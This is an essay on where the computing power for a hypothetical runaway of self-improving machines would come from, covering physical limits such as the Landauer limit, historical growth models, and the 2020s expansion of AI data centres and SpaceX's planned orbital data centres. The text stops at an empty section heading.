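# Where an Ever-Growing Supply of Computing Power Would Come From, and What Would Compete for It

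## The assumption of endless computing power, and how computing power is measured

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway in which machines greatly speed up progress by improving other machines. The term has other senses (Anders Sandberg counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*), but in most accounts a mind good enough at engineering designs a better mind, which then designs a better one again. These minds are usually software, so each needs a computer to run on. A mind that thinks faster, remembers more or tries out more designs before choosing one needs more computing power than its predecessor, unless a more efficient program makes up the difference. This raises the questions of where each further increase in computing power would come from and who else would want it.

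The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good based this argument on design skill alone and left out what the better machines would be made of and what would power them.

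Hardware plays a larger part in Vinge's version, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend on better computers, and Vinge extended the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress to predict that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. After that, still more intelligent entities would appear "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge did consider that the curve might flatten, because people might fail to automate the design work that further hardware improvement needs, rather than because matter or energy might run short.

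*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes the assumption of endless computing power explicit. Its default scenario is a society of software minds running on computers with "hyperbolically increasing computational resources", meaning resources that would become infinite at a definite date. It also quotes a well-known series in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Hutter thinks that with a fixed amount of computing power, an intelligence explosion "seems implausible", even if the algorithms keep improving. More computing power may still not be enough, because if a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the inhabitants would notice nothing and be no cleverer.

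### Operations, bits and watts

Computing power, or compute, is the rate at which machines perform elementary operations. At the lowest level, an operation is a step of logic on bits, which are binary digits (0 or 1). The operation AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that AND, NOT and an operation that copies a bit are enough to construct any logical function.

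People who measure computing for AI use a bigger unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. The amount of work in a FLOP depends on the length of the numbers. AI chips handle numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits, and a chip's peak speed roughly doubles each time the length halves. A figure in FLOP therefore means little without the number format.

Memory is a separate resource, also counted in bits. A physical system that can be in N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits, so a system with 1,024 possible states can hold ten. Entropy is, in effect, a measure of how many such states a system has, which is why Lloyd wrote that energy limits speed and entropy limits memory.

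An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, the same machines supply three times the effective compute without using more power.

In *AI chip sales*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the world's stock of AI chips, describes operations per second as the most useful single measure of computing power but an imperfect proxy, since it comes from specifications on paper. It also doesn't account for how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another. An index that does shows faster recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

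### Power supplied times operations per joule

A watt is a flow of energy, one joule per second. That makes it possible to write computing power as a product of two things:

**operations per second = joules per second × operations per joule**

This is an identity, so it holds for any computer. Engineers often quote efficiency in FLOP per second per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that serves as a common yardstick, draws 700 watts and performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the two gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same calculation works for the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which would draw over 10 gigawatts (10¹⁰ watts), not counting the rest of the data centre. That count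 uses 8-bit operations, and an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of those per second, so the stock could perform around 3 × 10²² operations per second, at about 3 × 10¹² per joule.

The identity also separates growth in electricity use from growth in efficiency. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips rises by about 40 percent a year. If chips in general keep pace with the leading ones, the electrical power that each quarter's new chips draw must be growing about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.4). Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth in computing power therefore comes from using more electricity.

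*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips built with CMOS, the standard technology, can become. It adds the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. It assumes that each 4-bit operation involves between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each using at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and perhaps thirty times that, and a similar number of wires. Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation uses about sixteen times as much energy, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, roughly 200 times what the H100 achieves. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. If efficiency rises by 40 percent a year, it would increase 200-fold in about sixteen years.

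If the price of electricity stays the same, a ceiling on operations per joule is also a ceiling on operations per dollar. This hardly mattered in 2023, because an H100 cost about $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. But however cheap chips become, the cost of electricity will still limit operations per dollar.

### The least energy that an erased bit can cost

Thermodynamics sets a limit on computing that applies whatever technology is used. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified this limit, which concerns the erasure of information, in 1961. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the machine become one. The laws of motion never merge two states of a closed system in this way, so the difference between them must pass from the memory into the surroundings, normally as heat. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation,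 and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) defends this reasoning against several critics but grants that it is, in a sense, a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics.

The minimum heat for each erased bit, the Landauer limit, is

**E = kT ln 2**

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for some 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit is proportional to temperature. A computer at 3 kelvins could erase a hundred times as many bits with the same joule, if cooling it cost nothing.

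Present machines use far more energy than the Landauer limit. A transistor takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch, around 3,500 times the limit, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The same paper estimates that a floating-point operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits of information. For 16-bit numbers that means 16 to 64 bits, and an H100 uses between 4 million and 15 million times the Landauer minimum on each operation. The gap is wider for a whole operation than for one transistor because each operation involves many transistors and a lot of wire. Even at the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, a conventional chip would still use tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

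Reversible computing avoids the minimum energy required to erase a bit, because a step that can run backwards erases nothing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls it the only way around this limit.

### Growing inward and growing outward

Hutter distinguished inward growth, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers, from outward growth, in which more and more matter is turned into computers that don't improve. This distinction fits closely with the identity, since raising operations per joule is inward growth and building another power station and another hall of chips is outward growth. The present expansion involves both.

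Inward growth ends at what Hutter and others call computronium, the best computer that physics allows for a given amount of matter. Lloyd calculated its maximum speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Splitting the energy among many processors does not change the total. For one kilogram of matter, with E = mc², the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even if each 8-bit operation on an AI chip counts as a thousand logical operations, that kilogram would be faster than all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 by some 25 orders of magnitude. Lloyd did not claim that such a computer could be built. His calculation assumes that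 all the energy is used for logic, while in an ordinary computer nearly all of it is locked up in the mass of the particles.

Outward growth ends when the accessible matter runs out, whether on Earth, in the galaxy or in the universe. It slows down long before then because nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, as Sandberg pointed out. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of an expansion at light speed, the reachable volume grows eightfold, which is three doublings. Computing power that doubled every two years would double five hundred times in the same period.

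Hutter thinks people outside the process have more to fear from outward growth than from inward growth, because the expanding machines would compete with them for matter. They could watch inward growth from a safe distance, though they would soon stop understanding what they saw.

### Three things that "unbounded" can mean

A claim that computing power could grow without bound may mean that its rate becomes infinite at some date. This fits Hutter's strict definition of a singularity as infinite change in finite time. Exponential growth does not meet that definition, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite at every date. Hutter expected the laws of physics to rule out the strict version, and Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. Sandberg also complained that critics take the word "singularity" too literally and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical,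 although most accounts do not involve infinity.

The claim may instead be about the total number of operations over all future time. An infinite total does not require growth. A machine running forever at a constant speed would achieve it, and so would one that slowed to half its first year's speed in the second year, a third in the third, and so on. But a machine that halved its speed every year would never complete more than two years' worth of work at its original speed. The total depends on how long the energy lasts and how many operations each joule supports. Krauss and Starkman argued in *Universal Limits on Computation* that the total is finite in a universe whose expansion accelerates, as ours appears to. Expansion carries distant matter out of reach, leaving at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules for any one observer to collect. It also fills space with very faint radiation that sets a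 lowest practical temperature. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for all time. This calculation assumes that processing each bit uses at least the Landauer limit of energy, so it leaves open what reversible machines could do.

In its weakest sense, "endless" means that growth would outlast everyone now alive, which requires only a finite increase in computing power. Krauss and Starkman's total would end Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every eighteen months or so, within 600 years, too late to affect anyone living. But even a lifetime of growth requires a very large increase. For a child born now who lives to eighty, doubling every two years means forty doublings, or a factor of 10¹². If conventional chips stop improving after a 200-fold gain in efficiency, and neither software nor a new kind of hardware makes up the difference,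 the remaining factor of five billion must come from power. Starting from 10 gigawatts, that is 5 × 10¹⁹ watts, about three hundred times all the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

### Who else wants it

Hutter thought that computing power would be scarce however much there was, because software minds would soon use up any amount and compete for more. Four uses would draw on the same supply. The first is redesign work, the computation that goes into improving minds, software or hardware, and it is the only use that the runaway itself requires. The second is new digital minds, which run as software and include emulations copied from human brains. The third is storing memories, records and backup copies, and the fourth is simulating past or possible worlds.

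## A doubling series that reaches infinity in four years

If computers do the research that makes computers faster, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, quantified this idea in a message to the Extropians, an email list for people interested in radical future technology. Yudkowsky (1996) started from the observation that computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are programs, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, meaning as much thinking as a researcher does in two years. A program on a machine twice as fast does that much thinking in one year. Yudkowsky concluded that computing power would become infinite four years after the programs caught up with human researchers.

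The first doubling takes two years, because the programs start out at human speed. They then move to the new machines and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

**2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years**

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the programs moved to faster machines continuously, instead of waiting for the end of each doubling, computing speed would reach infinity after about 2.9 years.

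Yudkowsky published an essay on the subject, *Staring Into the Singularity*, two days after the message. Hutter thought this was the most compelling argument for a singularity, but found it odd that Moore's law would predict its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

Hutter called the argument "Solomonoff's law", because Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, had worked out a similar one eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

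**dc/dt = R x**  and  **d(ln x)/dt = A c**

On the left, money buys new researchers, and it buys more of them as computers get cheaper. On the right, a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years and one twice as large would halve it every two. Together the equations give

**dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R**

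and c becomes infinite at a finite time for any positive R. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, and infinity arrives after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. A hundredfold cut in the budget causes a delay of only about 17 years, because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

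The budget in this model never grows. The community becomes infinite only because a dollar eventually buys an infinite amount of computing, so its growth is purely inward. A limit on operations per joule would also limit operations per dollar, which would stop the growth.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. Such a result usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, and Solomonoff thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling steadily. They had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Expecting the same from technologies that nobody had discovered yet was only "a faith based on performance of the past". Solomonoff instead forecast that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold (just under seven doublings) in the 11 years that the model takes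 to reach infinity at R = 0.1.

### The condition for infinite growth

Both arguments are special cases of a growth equation that Sandberg discusses:

**dX/dt = g X^φ**

X is the quantity that is growing, g scales how fast it grows, and the exponent φ describes how strongly its growth depends on its current size. When φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at time 1/((φ − 1) g X₀^(φ−1)), where X₀ is its starting value. When φ equals 1, growth is only exponential.

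Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before it. In Yudkowsky's series φ is 2, so every interval is half the previous one. One factor of X comes from a given amount of research raising computing power by a fixed percentage, and the other from the researchers' speed being proportional to computing power. Much weaker feedback would also be enough to reach infinity in a finite time. With φ = 1.1, each interval is only 7 percent shorter than the last, yet if the first doubling takes two years, infinity still arrives after about 30. With φ = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

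In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken the feedback and still reach infinity. If computing power rises only in proportion to the world's knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge and again reaches infinity in a finite time. Inward growth (more powerful computers) and outward growth (more computers) can therefore produce a runaway together, though neither would alone.

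Physicists are used to equations that produce infinities. Sandberg compares such growth models to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities and work well until one gets close to them. On this view, an infinity in a growth model is a sign that something the model leaves out will take over before growth becomes infinite. For computing power, the obvious candidates are the limits of matter and energy, so it matters how many doublings could happen before growth reached them.

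### The room that physics leaves

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room for progress remains, in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, set aside regulation and other human constraints and presented the estimate as a rough note.

For software, the estimate is about 12 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolating from earlier models, it expected that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If the two kinds of computation are equally useful, software could improve by five orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as a person. It could probably learn even more efficiently, since people spend little of their lives in concentrated study and evolution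 had to build brains under biological constraints. Allowing for better data and algorithms adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This is the least certain of the estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) arrived at the allowance for going beyond the brain by asking various people how efficiency might improve and how large they guessed the gains would be. In a later discussion of the paper, one of them called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider.

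For chips, Forethought relied on the Landauer limit. It assumed that an 8-bit operation has to erase about ten bits, eight because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and a couple more for the steps in between. A joule would then be enough for about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 10¹³ today, which leaves room for an improvement of six to seven orders of magnitude. The 200-fold improvement still possible with conventional chips would account for only about two of these, and the rest would need some other technology.

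How far chip production can grow depends on energy. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and thought it could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output in space would add about nine more.

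Chips, production on Earth and the Sun thus allow hardware to grow by about 20 orders of magnitude, or 66 doublings. The figure for the Sun may be a little low. Dividing the Sun's entire output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts by the 10 gigawatts that AI chips draw gives almost 17 orders of magnitude for production, compared with Forethought's 14. The difference is eight or nine doublings, which matters little because the series requires infinitely many.

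### Sixty-six doublings, with and without building time

In Yudkowsky's series, the 66th doubling would last 1.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Light travels half a millimetre in that time, so a signal could not cross a single chip, let alone a cloud of machines around the Sun. The series becomes physically impossible much earlier. The 18th doubling would take eight minutes, slightly less than sunlight takes to reach the Earth, so an instruction sent from Earth to build something near the Sun would arrive after the doubling was due to finish. By the end of that doubling, computing power would have grown about 260,000-fold, little more than five of the 20 orders of magnitude.

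The impossible speeds arise because the series counts only the time that researchers spend thinking. A better design adds no computing power until someone has made the chips, installed them and connected them to a supply of electricity. Suppose that this takes three months for every doubling, however clever the designers are:

| Doubling | Growth since the start | Research time for this doubling | Years since the start, research only | Years since the start, with three months of building per doubling |
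|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4th | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 10th | 1,000 | 1.4 days | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 18th | 260,000 | 8 minutes | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 40th | 10¹² | 0.1 milliseconds | 4.0 | 14 |
| 66th | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 picoseconds | 4.0 | 20.5 |

From the fifth doubling onward, building takes longer than research, and faster researchers soon make almost no difference. Even with infinitely fast researchers from the first day, the 66 doublings would take 16.5 years. Growth can never exceed one doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year. That limit is not far above the recent growth in effective compute for AI development, which Davidson and Houlden put at roughly tenfold a year. Their figure also includes better software and the growing amount of hardware that companies devote to the work.

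Adding any fixed delay to each doubling prevents the series from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth is still extremely fast if the delay is short. With a delay of one day, the 66 doublings would take four years and about two months. With a delay of one year, they would take 70 years. A three-month delay may well be too short, because each doubling requires as much new capacity as already exists, so the delay depends on how fast the number of factories can grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect the longest delays in chip production, where companies have to build new plants, and the shortest in software, where they only have to train new models.

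The series would reach infinity again only if building time kept shrinking along with research time. Machines can speed up construction, but they can't keep halving the time it takes forever, because they have to move matter.

### The objections of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's message the day after it appeared. Hanson (1996) argued that computing power is not the same thing as being smart, and that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think a doubling would keep taking two subjective years. In 1998 Hanson organised a wider debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen people commented on Vinge's essay, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians list that September.

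Hanson's own comment developed the point about subjective years. He argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Schools likewise teach the most valuable ideas first, and each further year of schooling eventually adds less. People who expect a runaway often assume instead that an engineer could repeatedly make itself 1 percent smarter without the task getting harder. Computers had been making engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, and Hanson explained this by saying that the design tasks had become harder at the same time.

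If every doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the intervals are 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the series reaches infinity after eight years instead of four. If every doubling takes twice as much work, the extra work exactly offsets the researchers' greater speed, each interval lasts two years, and Moore's law continues as before. If the work more than doubles, progress slows down. Yudkowsky's 1996 claim that recursive doubling would outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rose, holds only if doubling the hardware does not itself get harder.

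Moore's law is weaker evidence for Hanson's explanation than it may seem, because the engineers' minds never got faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later asked how much worse the next generation of chips would be if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. He thought it would be far wrong to expect progress to fall back to its level of ten years before. If so, the speed of their computers was only a small part of what the engineers needed. Hanson's better argument was that the number of researchers had grown without a matching fall in the doubling time, though he had no figures for this and asked the list for some. Researchers have since tried to measure how quickly AI research gets harder.

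Hanson did expect faster growth. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson argued that past breakthroughs had made growth faster without causing sudden jumps in quantity. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson wrote that the strongest case for something like a singularity was the historical trend, in which growth rates have jumped before and so may jump again. The trend lacked a theory to explain the next jump, and Hanson's best attempt at one was that the economy can't grow much faster than its supply of workers. Artificial workers would remove that limit, and growth might then depend on how quickly computer hardware improves. The economy could double every couple of years, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but still exponential growth.

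The philosopher Max More objected that the physical world is slow. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments. It would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and it could not change its surroundings quickly unless advanced robots or nanotechnology came first. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is the same objection as the three-month delay, and it applies to every step outside a computer. It limits the speed of growth but doesn't show that growth would be slow, since even doubling every three months would exhaust the whole solar system's energy within about two decades.

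Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, doubted that better hardware would produce better minds. If a computer can match a small insect today, he argued, one with a million times the speed and memory will give us only very fast insects. Anything smarter needs better design methods, which have to come either from slow human beings or from artificial evolution, and evolution is slow when each trial takes a long time in the real world. This was a reasonable worry in 1998, but developers have since found that neural networks trained with much more computing power become more capable as well as faster. Chislenko's objection also applies only to the beginning of the series, because once programs can do the work of human researchers, Yudkowsky's argument requires only that they become faster.

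By September 1998 Yudkowsky no longer relied on the doubling series. In a reply to Hanson, he called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless the person making it could describe exactly how to reach a given level of computing power (Yudkowsky 1998). He now listed several other assumptions, some of which would be enough for a runaway. One was that a technology such as nanotechnology could quickly manufacture huge amounts of computing power. Another was that a program using less computing power than a brain could surpass human intelligence, at least at designing computers or writing efficient software.

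Better software is a good answer to More, because a program that improves its own code doesn't have to wait for a factory. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software amount to 40 doublings. If each took a week of training on top of the shrinking research time, all 40 would take less than five years on existing computers. But this assumes that no doubling needs more research than the last, and nobody knows whether 40 doublings are possible. Once the software could improve no further, more computing power would have to come from better chips, or from more chips and the electricity to run them.

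## The data centres of the 2020s, on the ground and in orbit

The present expansion is the only case in which anyone has measured how fast companies can add chips and the electricity to run them. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a trend to quarterly sales of AI chips and found that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

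Estimates of that total differ. In January 2026 Epoch AI put it at 15 million H100-equivalents, while *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. The stock grows by about a third every quarter, so most of the gap could be explained if Epoch AI's count omitted the last few months of sales. The larger count comes to about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. If growth since then has matched Epoch AI's most recent measured rate of 2.6-fold a year, the total is now about 10²³ operations per second.

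The electricity figure is less certain. Epoch AI's 10 gigawatts covers only the chips. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a whole site needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, the world's stock would need 17 to 24 gigawatts. The website Tech Jack Solutions puts the figure at about 30. A middle value of 25 gigawatts, drawn continuously, would be 0.7 percent of the world's electricity, which averages around 3,500 gigawatts.

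Epoch AI found that the stock tripled in 2025, so companies installed 10 to 14 million H100-equivalents that year. At the 2023 price of $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $300 billion to $430 billion. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but buildings, cooling and networks cost extra, so the total for the year was probably still roughly in that range, or around 0.3 percent of world output.

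### How much comes from better chips

According to OpenAI's figures, its computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its electrical capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Each watt therefore supported about 1.7 times as much computing as before. Of the roughly four doublings in computing power, more than three came from using more electricity and less than one from more efficient chips.

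Spending has grown more slowly than computing power, because each unit of computing power has become cheaper. Companies worldwide installed 2.7 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, which is about how fast leading chips become more efficient, spending grew 1.9-fold. The number of chips is a less useful measure, because chips are getting bigger. Nvidia's B300 does more than twice the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100 and draws about twice the power. It now brings in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

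### Chips, electricity and money

Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. A new factory takes several years and tens of billions of dollars to build. TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) puts the cost of one that SpaceX plans with Intel at $55 billion. Production of AI chips has been able to grow faster than new factories alone would allow because manufacturers can switch existing lines from phone and personal computer chips to AI chips. That only works until AI chips fill most of the lines, and it doesn't ease shortages of other parts such as memory, whose price has climbed.

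TechInsights thinks power and buildings are tighter constraints than chips, which the industry saw as its main constraint in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A high-voltage line or a large power station often takes longer, so some owners generate electricity on site and bypass the grid.

So far AI's demand for power has been small enough for the world's power industry to absorb. World generation grows by around 3 percent, or roughly 100 gigawatts, a year. If AI's demand grows 1.8-fold a year from 25 gigawatts, it will rise by 20 gigawatts in the first year. After about three years, its annual increase would equal everything the industry now adds each year for all purposes. After eight or nine years, its total demand would equal all of today's generation.

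The money comes mainly from a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Companies with smaller profits, such as SpaceX, depend on investors. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the company's operations brought in $1.0 billion in cash and it used $16.7 billion for investment, four times as much as a year earlier. In June the company offered 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in all. Spending on this scale can continue only while investors expect the computing to pay for itself.

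### A rising share of a slowly growing economy

Even if investors stay willing, spending on AI computing can't keep growing at its present rate for long. It grows by about 90 percent a year and the world economy by about 3 percent, so nearly all of the increase comes from computing taking a larger share of the economy. A share of 0.3 percent rising at this rate would reach 10 percent in five or six years and 100 percent in about nine. The share has to level off before then, after which spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

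| | Spending, growth per year | Computing per dollar, growth per year | New computing power, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| After the share levels off | 1.03-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.44-fold | 23 months |
| After chips stop improving as well | 1.03-fold | none | 1.03-fold | 23 years |

The slowdown would come only about two years earlier if the share levelled off at 3 percent instead of 10. By the time the share reached 10 percent, yearly installations would be about 260 times as large as in 2025. That is growth of a little over two orders of magnitude, out of the 20 that Forethought considered possible for hardware.

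The expansion could continue if computing made the whole economy grow faster. To keep up the pace of 2025 with computing's share of the economy constant, the economy would have to grow 1.9-fold every year. Hanson's economy of artificial workers, which doubles every couple of years, would grow too slowly for that, though it would let new computing power double about once a year. If the share can't go much above 10 percent, the boost to growth has to arrive by the early 2030s. Otherwise the expansion will slow first, leaving less computing power to produce the boost.

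### A million satellites

One response to the shortage of electricity is to put the computers where sunlight is plentiful. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX points out that American electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year between 2008 and 2023, according to Eka's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026), an investor's summary of the filing. This is weaker evidence of a limit on supply than it looks, because demand was flat in those years and utilities had little reason to build. But it does mean that the industry has little recent experience of expanding generation.

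In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) confirms the number, gives the proposed altitudes as 500 to 2,000 kilometres, and quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step" towards a civilisation that uses all of the Sun's power. The FCC granted the licence on 25 November for altitudes up to 1,002 kilometres. David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, quotes the agency's finding that the project would let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology".

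The power figures come from a video that SpaceX released in June 2026 about its first design, AI1, as the FCC's notice contains none. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* reports that the satellite has a span of 70 metres and that its computers average 120 kilowatts, with a peak of 150. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* reports that Musk later raised the peak to 250 kilowatts. At an average of 120 kilowatts, a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, the total that Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives for the full constellation. This is about five times what AI data centres on the ground use now. If consumption on the ground kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 120 gigawatts in less than three years.

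### Sunlight and heat

Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. A panel on the ground receives about 1,000 at best, and averages roughly 170 to 250 over nights, clouds and low winter sun. In Project Suncatcher, its study of orbital data centres, Google estimates that a panel in orbit receives up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground at middle latitudes (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). SpaceX's figure is more than five times.

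A satellite has to follow the line between day and night to get nearly constant sunlight. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly twists the plane of an orbit, and at the right altitude and tilt the plane turns exactly once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. Google would put all its satellites in such an orbit, but SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout in which half of the 998,240 satellites fly in orbits tilted by about 30 degrees. Those satellites would spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so they would need batteries or have to stop working in the dark.

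Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away, but in a vacuum it can leave only as infrared radiation. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

**power = 2 × ε × σ × area × T⁴**

where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε, about 0.9 for a good radiator, measures how well the surface emits. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) each square metre of panel sheds about 830 watts, so 120 kilowatts need 145 square metres. At 350 kelvins (77 °C) about 78 would do, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, and hot chips fail sooner. Sunlight and the Earth's own warmth also heat the panel, so a real one has to be somewhat larger.

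Cooling is therefore possible, and the radiator can be smaller than the solar array. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* gives 250 watts per square metre for AI1's array, so the array would cover 600 square metres. Keeping the weight down is harder. BGR also gives 70 kilowatts per ton, so a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh about two tonnes. A rack of Nvidia chips with similar power weighs about 1.4 tonnes on the ground, before anyone adds solar panels, radiators or thrusters, so engineers would have to strip it down a great deal. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by building the solar cells, chips and radiator into the same panels.

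### Chips that nobody can repair

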